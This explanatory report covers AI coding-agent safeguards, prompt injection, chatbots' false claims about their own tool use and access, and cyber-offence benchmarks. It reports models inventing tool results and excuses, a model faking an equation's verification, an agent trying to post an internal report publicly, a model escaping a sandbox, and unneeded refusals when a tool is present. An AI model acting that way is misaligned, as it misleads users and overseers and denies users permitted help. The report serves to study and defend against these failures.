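An approval prompt lets a person block an action before the model takes it, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was a coding study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. About one in ten commands, 110 in total, got past both the testers and auto mode.

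The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Even so, the difference is large enough that it would probably remain with more careful users, which makes approval prompts a weak safeguard when they appear dozens of times a day.

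In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions that the first one requests. It blocks those that go beyond the user's instructions, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to result from hostile text. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check stopped it. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to leak anything. It had more access than the task required.

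Auto mode also did better in data from real use, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

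The check misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

Users can also turn the protections off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Codex has an equivalent setting with "danger" in its name. Any estimate of what coding agents can reach has to include these sessions as well as those that use the default settings.

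The operating system or a separate machine enforces a sandbox, so it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Codex uses one by default when it runs on a user's computer. In the cloud version, setup programs can use stored passwords and the internet. Before the agent starts, the system removes the passwords and cuts the connection, unless the user has chosen to keep the connection. This is a good design because even a completely misdirected agent can't leak passwords that have been removed.

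Claude Code also has a sandbox for commands, but users have to switch it on. The University of Vermont says users' most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything. It covers shell commands, but Claude Code's own file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the computer. Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine to restrict those too. These protections depend on the sandbox itself having no flaws, and OpenAI's models have already found a way out of a sandbox.

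A network allowlist names the internet addresses that an agent may contact and blocks the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company's own staff use Codex with such a list, and that unfamiliar addresses require approval. An allowlist may not cover every connection. In Cowork, the network settings don't apply to web search, page fetching or connectors, so an agent whose commands have no internet access may still be able to send an email through a connected account. To find out what an agent can reach, a user has to check all its routes to the outside, including those controlled from other settings pages.

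### Effects of plain text

A model with no tools can still affect the world, because programs and people act on text. For example, Claude's chat app can display part of a reply as an "artifact", such as a small web app. The model only writes the code as text, and the chat app runs it. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula starts calculating when someone opens the file.

Some developers write programs that search a model's ordinary reply for a decision and then act on it. Anthropic advises them to use a tool call instead, because it has a fixed structure, and this advice implies that the practice exists. Such a program is a harness, even if its developer doesn't think of it as one. If a shop's software issues a refund whenever the model's reply contains the word "approved", the model has access to the shop's money. The API request wouldn't show this access, because it lists no tools.

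A user can also do the harness's work by copying a command from a chatbot's reply and running it in a terminal, where it has all of that user's permissions. Reading the command first is a real safeguard for users who understand it. But people often ask chatbots for commands they couldn't have written themselves, and for many of them reading the command offers little protection.

### Prompt injection

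An agent's context mixes the user's instructions with text from elsewhere, such as web pages, emails and documents. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to summarise their emails, and one email, from an attacker, tells Claude to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. If the attack works, Claude follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

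A language model receives commands and data as tokens in one sequence, whereas conventional programs can keep them separate. Companies train their models to treat a user's message and a tool's result differently, but this learned tendency isn't guaranteed to hold. An attacker who gets an agent to follow instructions in a tool's result doesn't need to break into the user's computer, because the agent already has access and acts with the user's permissions.

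According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if the agent reads material from outside the sources the user trusts and is able to do something harmful. The four set-ups above therefore carry very different risks. In a plain chat with an upload, a hidden instruction in the report could distort the summary, but it couldn't send the report anywhere. In a code sandbox with internet access, it could leak private data from the conversation or a connected account. On a laptop, any file is potentially at risk.

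Removing either condition makes an attack much harder. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with the sandbox's network access switched off, so that the code can't send data out even if an attack succeeds. But the same two conditions make an agent useful. An assistant that handles someone's email, for example, has to read messages from strangers and send replies.

Companies therefore try to make attacks fail even when both conditions hold. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions and scans outside material before it enters the context. Claude Code reads web pages in a separate context window, which keeps their full text out of the main conversation. Auto mode then checks whether the resulting actions match what the user asked for.

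Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to measure how well this works. The testers wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
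| Claude Code, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks, so most of the protection in this test came from the models. Automatic review made a bigger difference for Codex, reducing successful attacks from 137 in 720 attempts to 42. Both products used the testers' browser software, which lacked the safeguards that the companies build into their own. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

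Attacks could still succeed despite a score of zero. Even if they would work in a few percent of new scenarios, they could all fail by chance in a test of only 72. The testers also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack against the current model until it works. Anthropic tells Cowork users that the risk is "still non-zero" and advises them to keep financial documents out of the folders they connect.

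## What chatbots say about their own access

A chatbot's answer about what it can access is weak evidence, even though asking is the easiest way to check. Like any other reply, the answer depends only on the model's weights and the text in its context.

The weights come from training text, which is always older than the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, and it came out in September. Its training text can't include the settings that someone chose on a laptop in October, but probably contains years of writing about older chatbots, many of which couldn't browse the web or run code.

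The context is more useful because the harness can put current facts there. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions in the Claude apps, which include the model's name and some facts about Anthropic's products. An earlier version, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists Claude Code, Cowork and agents for browsers and spreadsheets, and states that Claude has no further details. This list lets a model report that Cowork exists, but not whether the user has connected a folder to it.

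The context usually describes the available tools too, so a model can often list them correctly. But the context can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic told Claude models in test prompts that they had no internet connection. An operator could also include false information on purpose. Anthropic found that when the harm seems low, the model behind Fable 5.1 follows system prompt instructions to make false statements more often than recent Claude models do. A company could therefore instruct a chatbot to deny that it can access customer records, and the denial might be convincing.

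### Reports of work that never happened

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly told testers that it had run Python programs. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When testers pointed out errors in the results, it made up explanations, such as having copied a number incorrectly.

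Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct answers may not penalise a false account of how the model reached them. The software also removed o3's intermediate reasoning from the context after each reply, so if a user then asked how o3 had found an answer, the model could no longer refer to that reasoning and generated a plausible story instead.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's testing and risks, that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. To reduce the problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

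In similar tests, Anthropic gave its models requests that needed a tool they didn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, its summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result, as if a command line or database had responded. Mythos Preview said it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative.

The table shows how often the models gave a false or misleading reply.

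| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't remove | o3: 47% | GPT-5 thinking: 17% |
| Web research with a broken browsing tool | o3: 61% | GPT-5 thinking: 11% |
| Question about a missing image | o3: 87% | GPT-5 thinking: 9% |
| Request that needs a missing tool | Claude Opus 4.6: 74% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15% |

The missing-image test gives an idea of how much a claim of access is worth. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that an image reached the chatbot, and the chatbot answers as though it did. If it always does so when the image is there, and does so in a fraction *r* of cases when it isn't, then:

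P(image arrived | chatbot answers as though it did) = 1 / (1 + r)

The probability rises only from 50% to 53% with o3's rate of 0.87, so the answer provides almost no evidence. With GPT-5 thinking's rate of 0.09, the probability rises to 92%.

OpenAI chose situations likely to produce false claims, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. It also used software to check the models' intermediate reasoning in a representative set of conversations. The software flagged deception of any kind in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 thinking. These figures are rough because, in a separate test, about a fifth of the software's flags were wrong and it missed about a sixth of the deceptive conversations.

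Models have continued to improve in 2026, though not with every release. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the missing-tool test than Opus 4.5, which gave a false reply 65% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations. The model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and much less often promised to keep working in the background when the product couldn't do so.

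OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports about their actions, tools or checks. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a second test, where a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions that its products include to discourage such behaviour. Anthropic likewise found that Fable 5.1's underlying model was less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

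Users of the best current models should therefore see far fewer invented actions than o3 users did. But many products run on older or cheaper models, and a badly designed harness can make any model look dishonest.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 33,583 records of 13 older models using simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The models reported results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of records, depending on the model. Much of this came from a flaw in the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool requests. For example, a model could request the weather in Mumbai and then, without waiting for a result, write a final answer that included a temperature. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. If it had stopped the model after the request and returned a real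 result, the model would have had less opportunity to invent one.

The invented results could also fool people. Gurram compared the judgements of three human annotators with those of a program that recalculated the correct results. The annotators and the program disagreed on 18 of 85 records. In eight of those, most of the annotators accepted the agent's answer even though it had run no tool. The annotators could check the answers only against a description of the task. A user who asks a chatbot for information is usually in the same position, so a plausible answer is not evidence that a tool ran.

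### When the tool runs but returns nothing

A model can also invent an answer after a real tool call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, by making it call a tool for facts such as a bank balance or a stock level. The tool always returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave an answer that the result couldn't support or blamed a rule or limitation that didn't exist.

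How often the model answered dishonestly depended mainly on how the tool reported the failure. Under the main prompt, the model never did so when the tool returned an error message, but did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure includes replies that repeated the unusable value, which most users would notice, so convincing made-up answers were probably rarer.

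Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None of them specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence, which required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

### Denials of access

Chatbots also deny abilities they have. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) collects stock phrases from undergraduates' conversations, such as "I don't have browsing capabilities" and a claim that a text-based model can't run code. These may have been true when ChatGPT wrote them. But according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, ChatGPT has browsing on by default, so the first would now be false for most users. A model that has learned such phrases from old conversations could repeat them in a product where they are no longer true.

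When a product can't do what a user asks, a plain refusal is helpful, but users don't always get one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines how models responded to such requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Some refused, gave a qualified answer or steered the user to a different task. Others pretended to comply, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. A user who has had several of these responses may reasonably disbelieve a refusal, and some users insisted that the model could do what it had just declined to do.

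Researchers have measured false denials less thoroughly than false claims. The best evidence comes from *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 500 questions that a model can answer from its own knowledge. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when a related but unnecessary tool was available.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one example, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. The model seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4%.

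The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. Paturi and colleagues didn't test file access, so their results don't show how often chatbots falsely deny having it. But the results show that when a chatbot says "I can only do X", this may reflect the wording of a tool description more than any real limit.

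False excuses were rare in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. By their figures, one of the 688 replies under the main prompt withheld the value and gave a false reason, such as being unable to access account balances. Under a neutral prompt, 12 replies did so. But the experiment forced the model to call the tool before replying, whereas in an ordinary chat a model may deny having access without trying.

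### How a user can check

The best check on a chatbot's claim to have done something is the product's record of tool calls. Many products show these calls in the conversation, sometimes behind a line that the user has to click. The harness produces the record as it carries out each action, so it doesn't depend on the model's account. If a chatbot says it has saved a file but the full record shows no tool call, it almost certainly hasn't saved anything. Asking the chatbot to print the record doesn't help, because models can write imitation tool calls into their replies, as Anthropic found.

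An agent may have had access to information even if the record contains no tool call, because the harness can put an uploaded document or a saved memory directly into the context. When the agent runs a program, the record may also leave out some of the files the program opened.

A successful tool call also doesn't prove that the answer depends on its result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models that could use tools to examine images, and found that they often requested a new view and then didn't use it. In a case at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, but the script had set the result to the known target value. Someone who checked only that the script had run would have missed this.

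When a chatbot says it doesn't have access to something, the best way to check is to look at the permission settings. If it says it can't read a folder, but the settings show that the user has connected the folder and allowed reading, the chatbot is probably wrong. The settings for connectors, browser control and memory are also worth checking. Settings show what the product allows but not what the agent has done, and a command that runs with the user's full permissions may reach more than they indicate.

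A more direct test is to ask for a fact that only the file could supply. For example, a user can save a random six-digit number in a new text file, leave the number out of the file's name, and ask for it in a new conversation. A guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that the system read the file. With an existing document, the user can ask for something the model couldn't infer from the title or find online, such as the last figure in a table near the end. A question about the opening page wouldn't show whether the harness loaded the whole document or only the first part.

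A correct answer shows only that the system could read that file at that moment, not what else it can read or whether it can change anything. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had access without using it. The user can then explicitly ask the model to open the file, and can check the record for a tool call.

A user can test whether a chatbot can save files to their computer by asking it to create one and then looking for it in the computer's file browser. If the file isn't there, the chatbot may have falsely claimed to save it, or it may have saved it in a sandbox on the company's servers.

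## Controlled tests of hacking

Researchers test whether an agent can hack a system by hiding a random string, called a flag, where only a successful break-in could reach it, and telling the agent to fetch it. A random number in a text file can similarly show whether a chatbot has read the file.

In these tests, the testers instruct an agent to attack a target they own, so the results measure whether it can hack, not whether it would do so uninstructed. The tests differ mainly in how much of an attack they cover, from very little in a small puzzle with one deliberate weakness to most of it in a simulated company network.

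### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Human hackers have long competed in capture-the-flag contests, where each puzzle is a small target designed to be breakable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, adopted the format early. In 2023, most evaluations consisted of graded questions and answers, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from the institute. AISI started with puzzles instead. It often had little time with a model before its release, so it wanted tests that a computer could run and score.

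AISI's puzzles have four levels of difficulty. The hardest typically require more than ten years of experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, and it has timed experts on more than a third of them. It can then calculate a model's time horizon, the length of puzzle that the model solves 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows each year by a factor of

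2^(12/d)

In November 2025, AISI put *d* at 8 months, which makes the horizon nearly three times longer each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times longer each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

It is unclear how far they beat them, because the test had too few hard puzzles. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. They did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

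Puzzles can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could break into a real system, because each puzzle tests a single skill on a target known to have a solution.

### Exploiting known flaws

Flaws already found and fixed in real software make a more realistic test. In the simplest version, a model only has to reproduce the flaw. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 past flaws, and a model succeeds if it makes the program crash. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concludes that this test has essentially no room left to measure improvement.

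Controlling a program is much harder than crashing it, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do it. Of the 898 flaws it uses, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs the code in web pages, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours and one attempt to build an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, which is the only way to read the flag.

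A second agent then reads the record of each successful run to decide whether the exploit used the flaw in question. Two of the researchers judged 58 runs by hand. One judging agent reached the same verdict as them on all 58, and another did on 56. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but some of the paper's other authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it tests.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured with the given flaw | Solved again with standard defences on |
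|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The official score, shown in the middle column, is about 17% for Mythos Preview. In another 69 cases, it captured the flag through a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided that it couldn't exploit the given flaw and searched the program for another. A company assessing the danger of one particular flaw would rightly count these runs as failures, but they still show that the agent can break into software, and are arguably more impressive than the official successes. The better measure of that ability is therefore 226 out of 898, or about a quarter.

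Modern software normally runs with several standard defences against exploits, which the researchers switched off for the main experiment. When they repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, the models solved far fewer, as the last column shows. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The defences clearly work, but they used to stop nearly every attacker without exceptional skill, so a model that gets past them even in 45 cases is a serious problem for the people who maintain the software.

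Failed attempts made up most of the cost. GPT-5.5's computation cost an average of $34.55 per task, so the whole benchmark cost about $31,000, or about $260 per success. Each success cost about $420 with GPT-5.4 and about $1,300 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A score of 100% is impossible, because some of the flaws can't be exploited in this way. The researchers told Epoch AI that they think 60–70% of the flaws can be. If the figure is 65%, about 584 tasks have a solution, and Mythos Preview solved 157 of them, or 27%.

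Scores have risen a great deal since May. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which discusses OpenAI's own figures, gives that model 42.4% on ExploitGym. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, that would be about 380 of them, or roughly two-thirds of those that have a solution. OpenAI may have allowed more time than the original two hours, so the comparison is rough. (ExploitGym was also the test that OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.)

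GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a smaller test with 41 flaws in the same browser component. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39.0%. The model's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, the newer flaws may be harder, or both. In any case, the lower score is a better guide to what the model could do with a newly reported flaw.

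### Searching for unknown flaws

An attacker who relies on reported flaws can succeed only against people who haven't installed the fix. An unreported flaw works against everyone who uses the software, but it is difficult to test whether a model can find one, because the testers don't know which flaws exist.

Irregular, a security company, avoids the problem by setting a goal instead of planting a flaw. In its FrontierCyber test, a model receives a current piece of software or hardware and a task, such as gaining access it shouldn't have, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

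| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Only the elite challenges were clearly harder than the rest. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw, so the 86 successes don't amount to 86 new discoveries. But GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several flaws that nobody had reported, some of them in widely used software. Irregular has told the owners and published no details.

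Irregular worked with OpenAI on these tests, and security companies gain customers when people worry about security. Still, the report includes both flattering and unflattering results for the model, and the owner of a real product can check whether a newly reported flaw exists.

### Simulated company networks

A break-in at a company takes dozens of steps across several machines, and an agent that is good at each step may still lose track of the overall task. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing the whole sequence.

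*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by AISI, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. Taking control of its whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On both, the agent starts with a foothold inside a network that nobody is defending.

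The study found that results improved with the logarithm of the computing budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens gets an agent four steps further, going from 10 million to 100 million should add about four more. The study found no point at which these gains stopped. The pattern doesn't seem to hold for every individual model, since Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, the oldest model in AISI's comparison, stopped improving long before it reached its limit of 10 million tokens. Newer models are apparently more skilled at each step and can also keep making progress on a long job.

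Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The table includes a later version of Mythos Preview and AISI's newest range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
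| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. If two versions of a model were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes in ten attempts would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower is also little evidence of what it could do with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

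AISI acknowledges that the first two ranges are easy. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses the test, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three ranges with better security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.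 AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on such tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy, a range that represents a company doing secret commercial research, to last. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The range follows much of the usual advice on defending a network, and its designers left no way in that they knew of, whereas earlier ranges had a deliberate route through them.

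The agent began with a machine connected to the network but no passwords. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

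Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. An agent with a success rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is far too large to be chance. AISI says the agents also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

However, a mistake in the network's configuration gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended and let them skip a stage of the attack. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Nobody knows how many runs would have succeeded without these advantages, but a real company's network would have mistakes and missing updates too, probably more of them.

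OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-secured critical systems without human help. A model also reaches this threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-secured target, given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models have now reached it.

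Irregular, by contrast, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning those with the strongest protection. Both findings can be true. A single product that specialists have spent years securing may have no flaw that the model can find and exploit, while a network gives an attacker many products to try, as well as the connections between them. If so, Zero Energy better indicates the danger to an ordinary company, and FrontierCyber's elite challenges better indicate the danger to a phone's operating system.

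It is unclear from either source how far ahead OpenAI is. Mythos 5 didn't complete AISI's hardest range, but it is no longer Anthropic's best model. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, match or exceed Mythos 5 on the company's own hacking tests. OpenAI launched a specialised model in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real.

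### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model was far better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting flaws. Most outsiders couldn't test the claim because Anthropic had restricted access to the model, saying it was dangerous, and some suspected a sales pitch. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a comment that the announcement "smells overhyped" and that the role of humans in the results wasn't clear.

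The sceptics soon had a better argument. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported, AISI found OpenAI's new model about as capable as Mythos Preview, and its launch brought no wave of disasters. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, put himself at "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated. (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, also gives the case that they hadn't.)

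Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because these intervals overlap, the index is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than that it was ahead of GPT-5.5.

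Epoch AI gives two explanations for why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also so nearly solved that a better model had little room to score higher. The released version scored higher than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym.

Mythos Preview solved more ExploitGym tasks overall and was probably better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but by a smaller margin than the totals suggest. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the tasks involving the core of Linux, while Mythos Preview solved only 12, and Wang and colleagues regard success on these tasks as an especially important sign of advanced ability. Mythos Preview also worked from an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't have.

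The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge, because most of the tests in the index measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported in their software. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

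Some evidence suggests that other AI tools would have found the same flaws. The security company AISLE says that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already located may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked piece of free software. Its developers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

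Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them is unclear. Its main advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by building a working exploit. This reading is convincing, and a later model shows that the two abilities can develop unevenly. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

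Later models weakened the suspicion that Anthropic had invented the danger. Within eight months, OpenAI had models that did far better than Mythos Preview, and anyone could download a model that performed about as well as Mythos Preview's successor. AISI has suggested that such abilities are a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, a company could hardly avoid them by not training for them.

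### Safeguards and defenders

Nearly all the best results come from models with their safeguards switched off, unlike the versions most people use. Wang and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, and every attempt failed. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before its first action.

The researchers didn't try to get past the filters, as an attacker would. OpenAI tests for this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and an attacker can make many attempts. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, so an attacker who gets one answer may still be stopped before completing an attack that takes hours.

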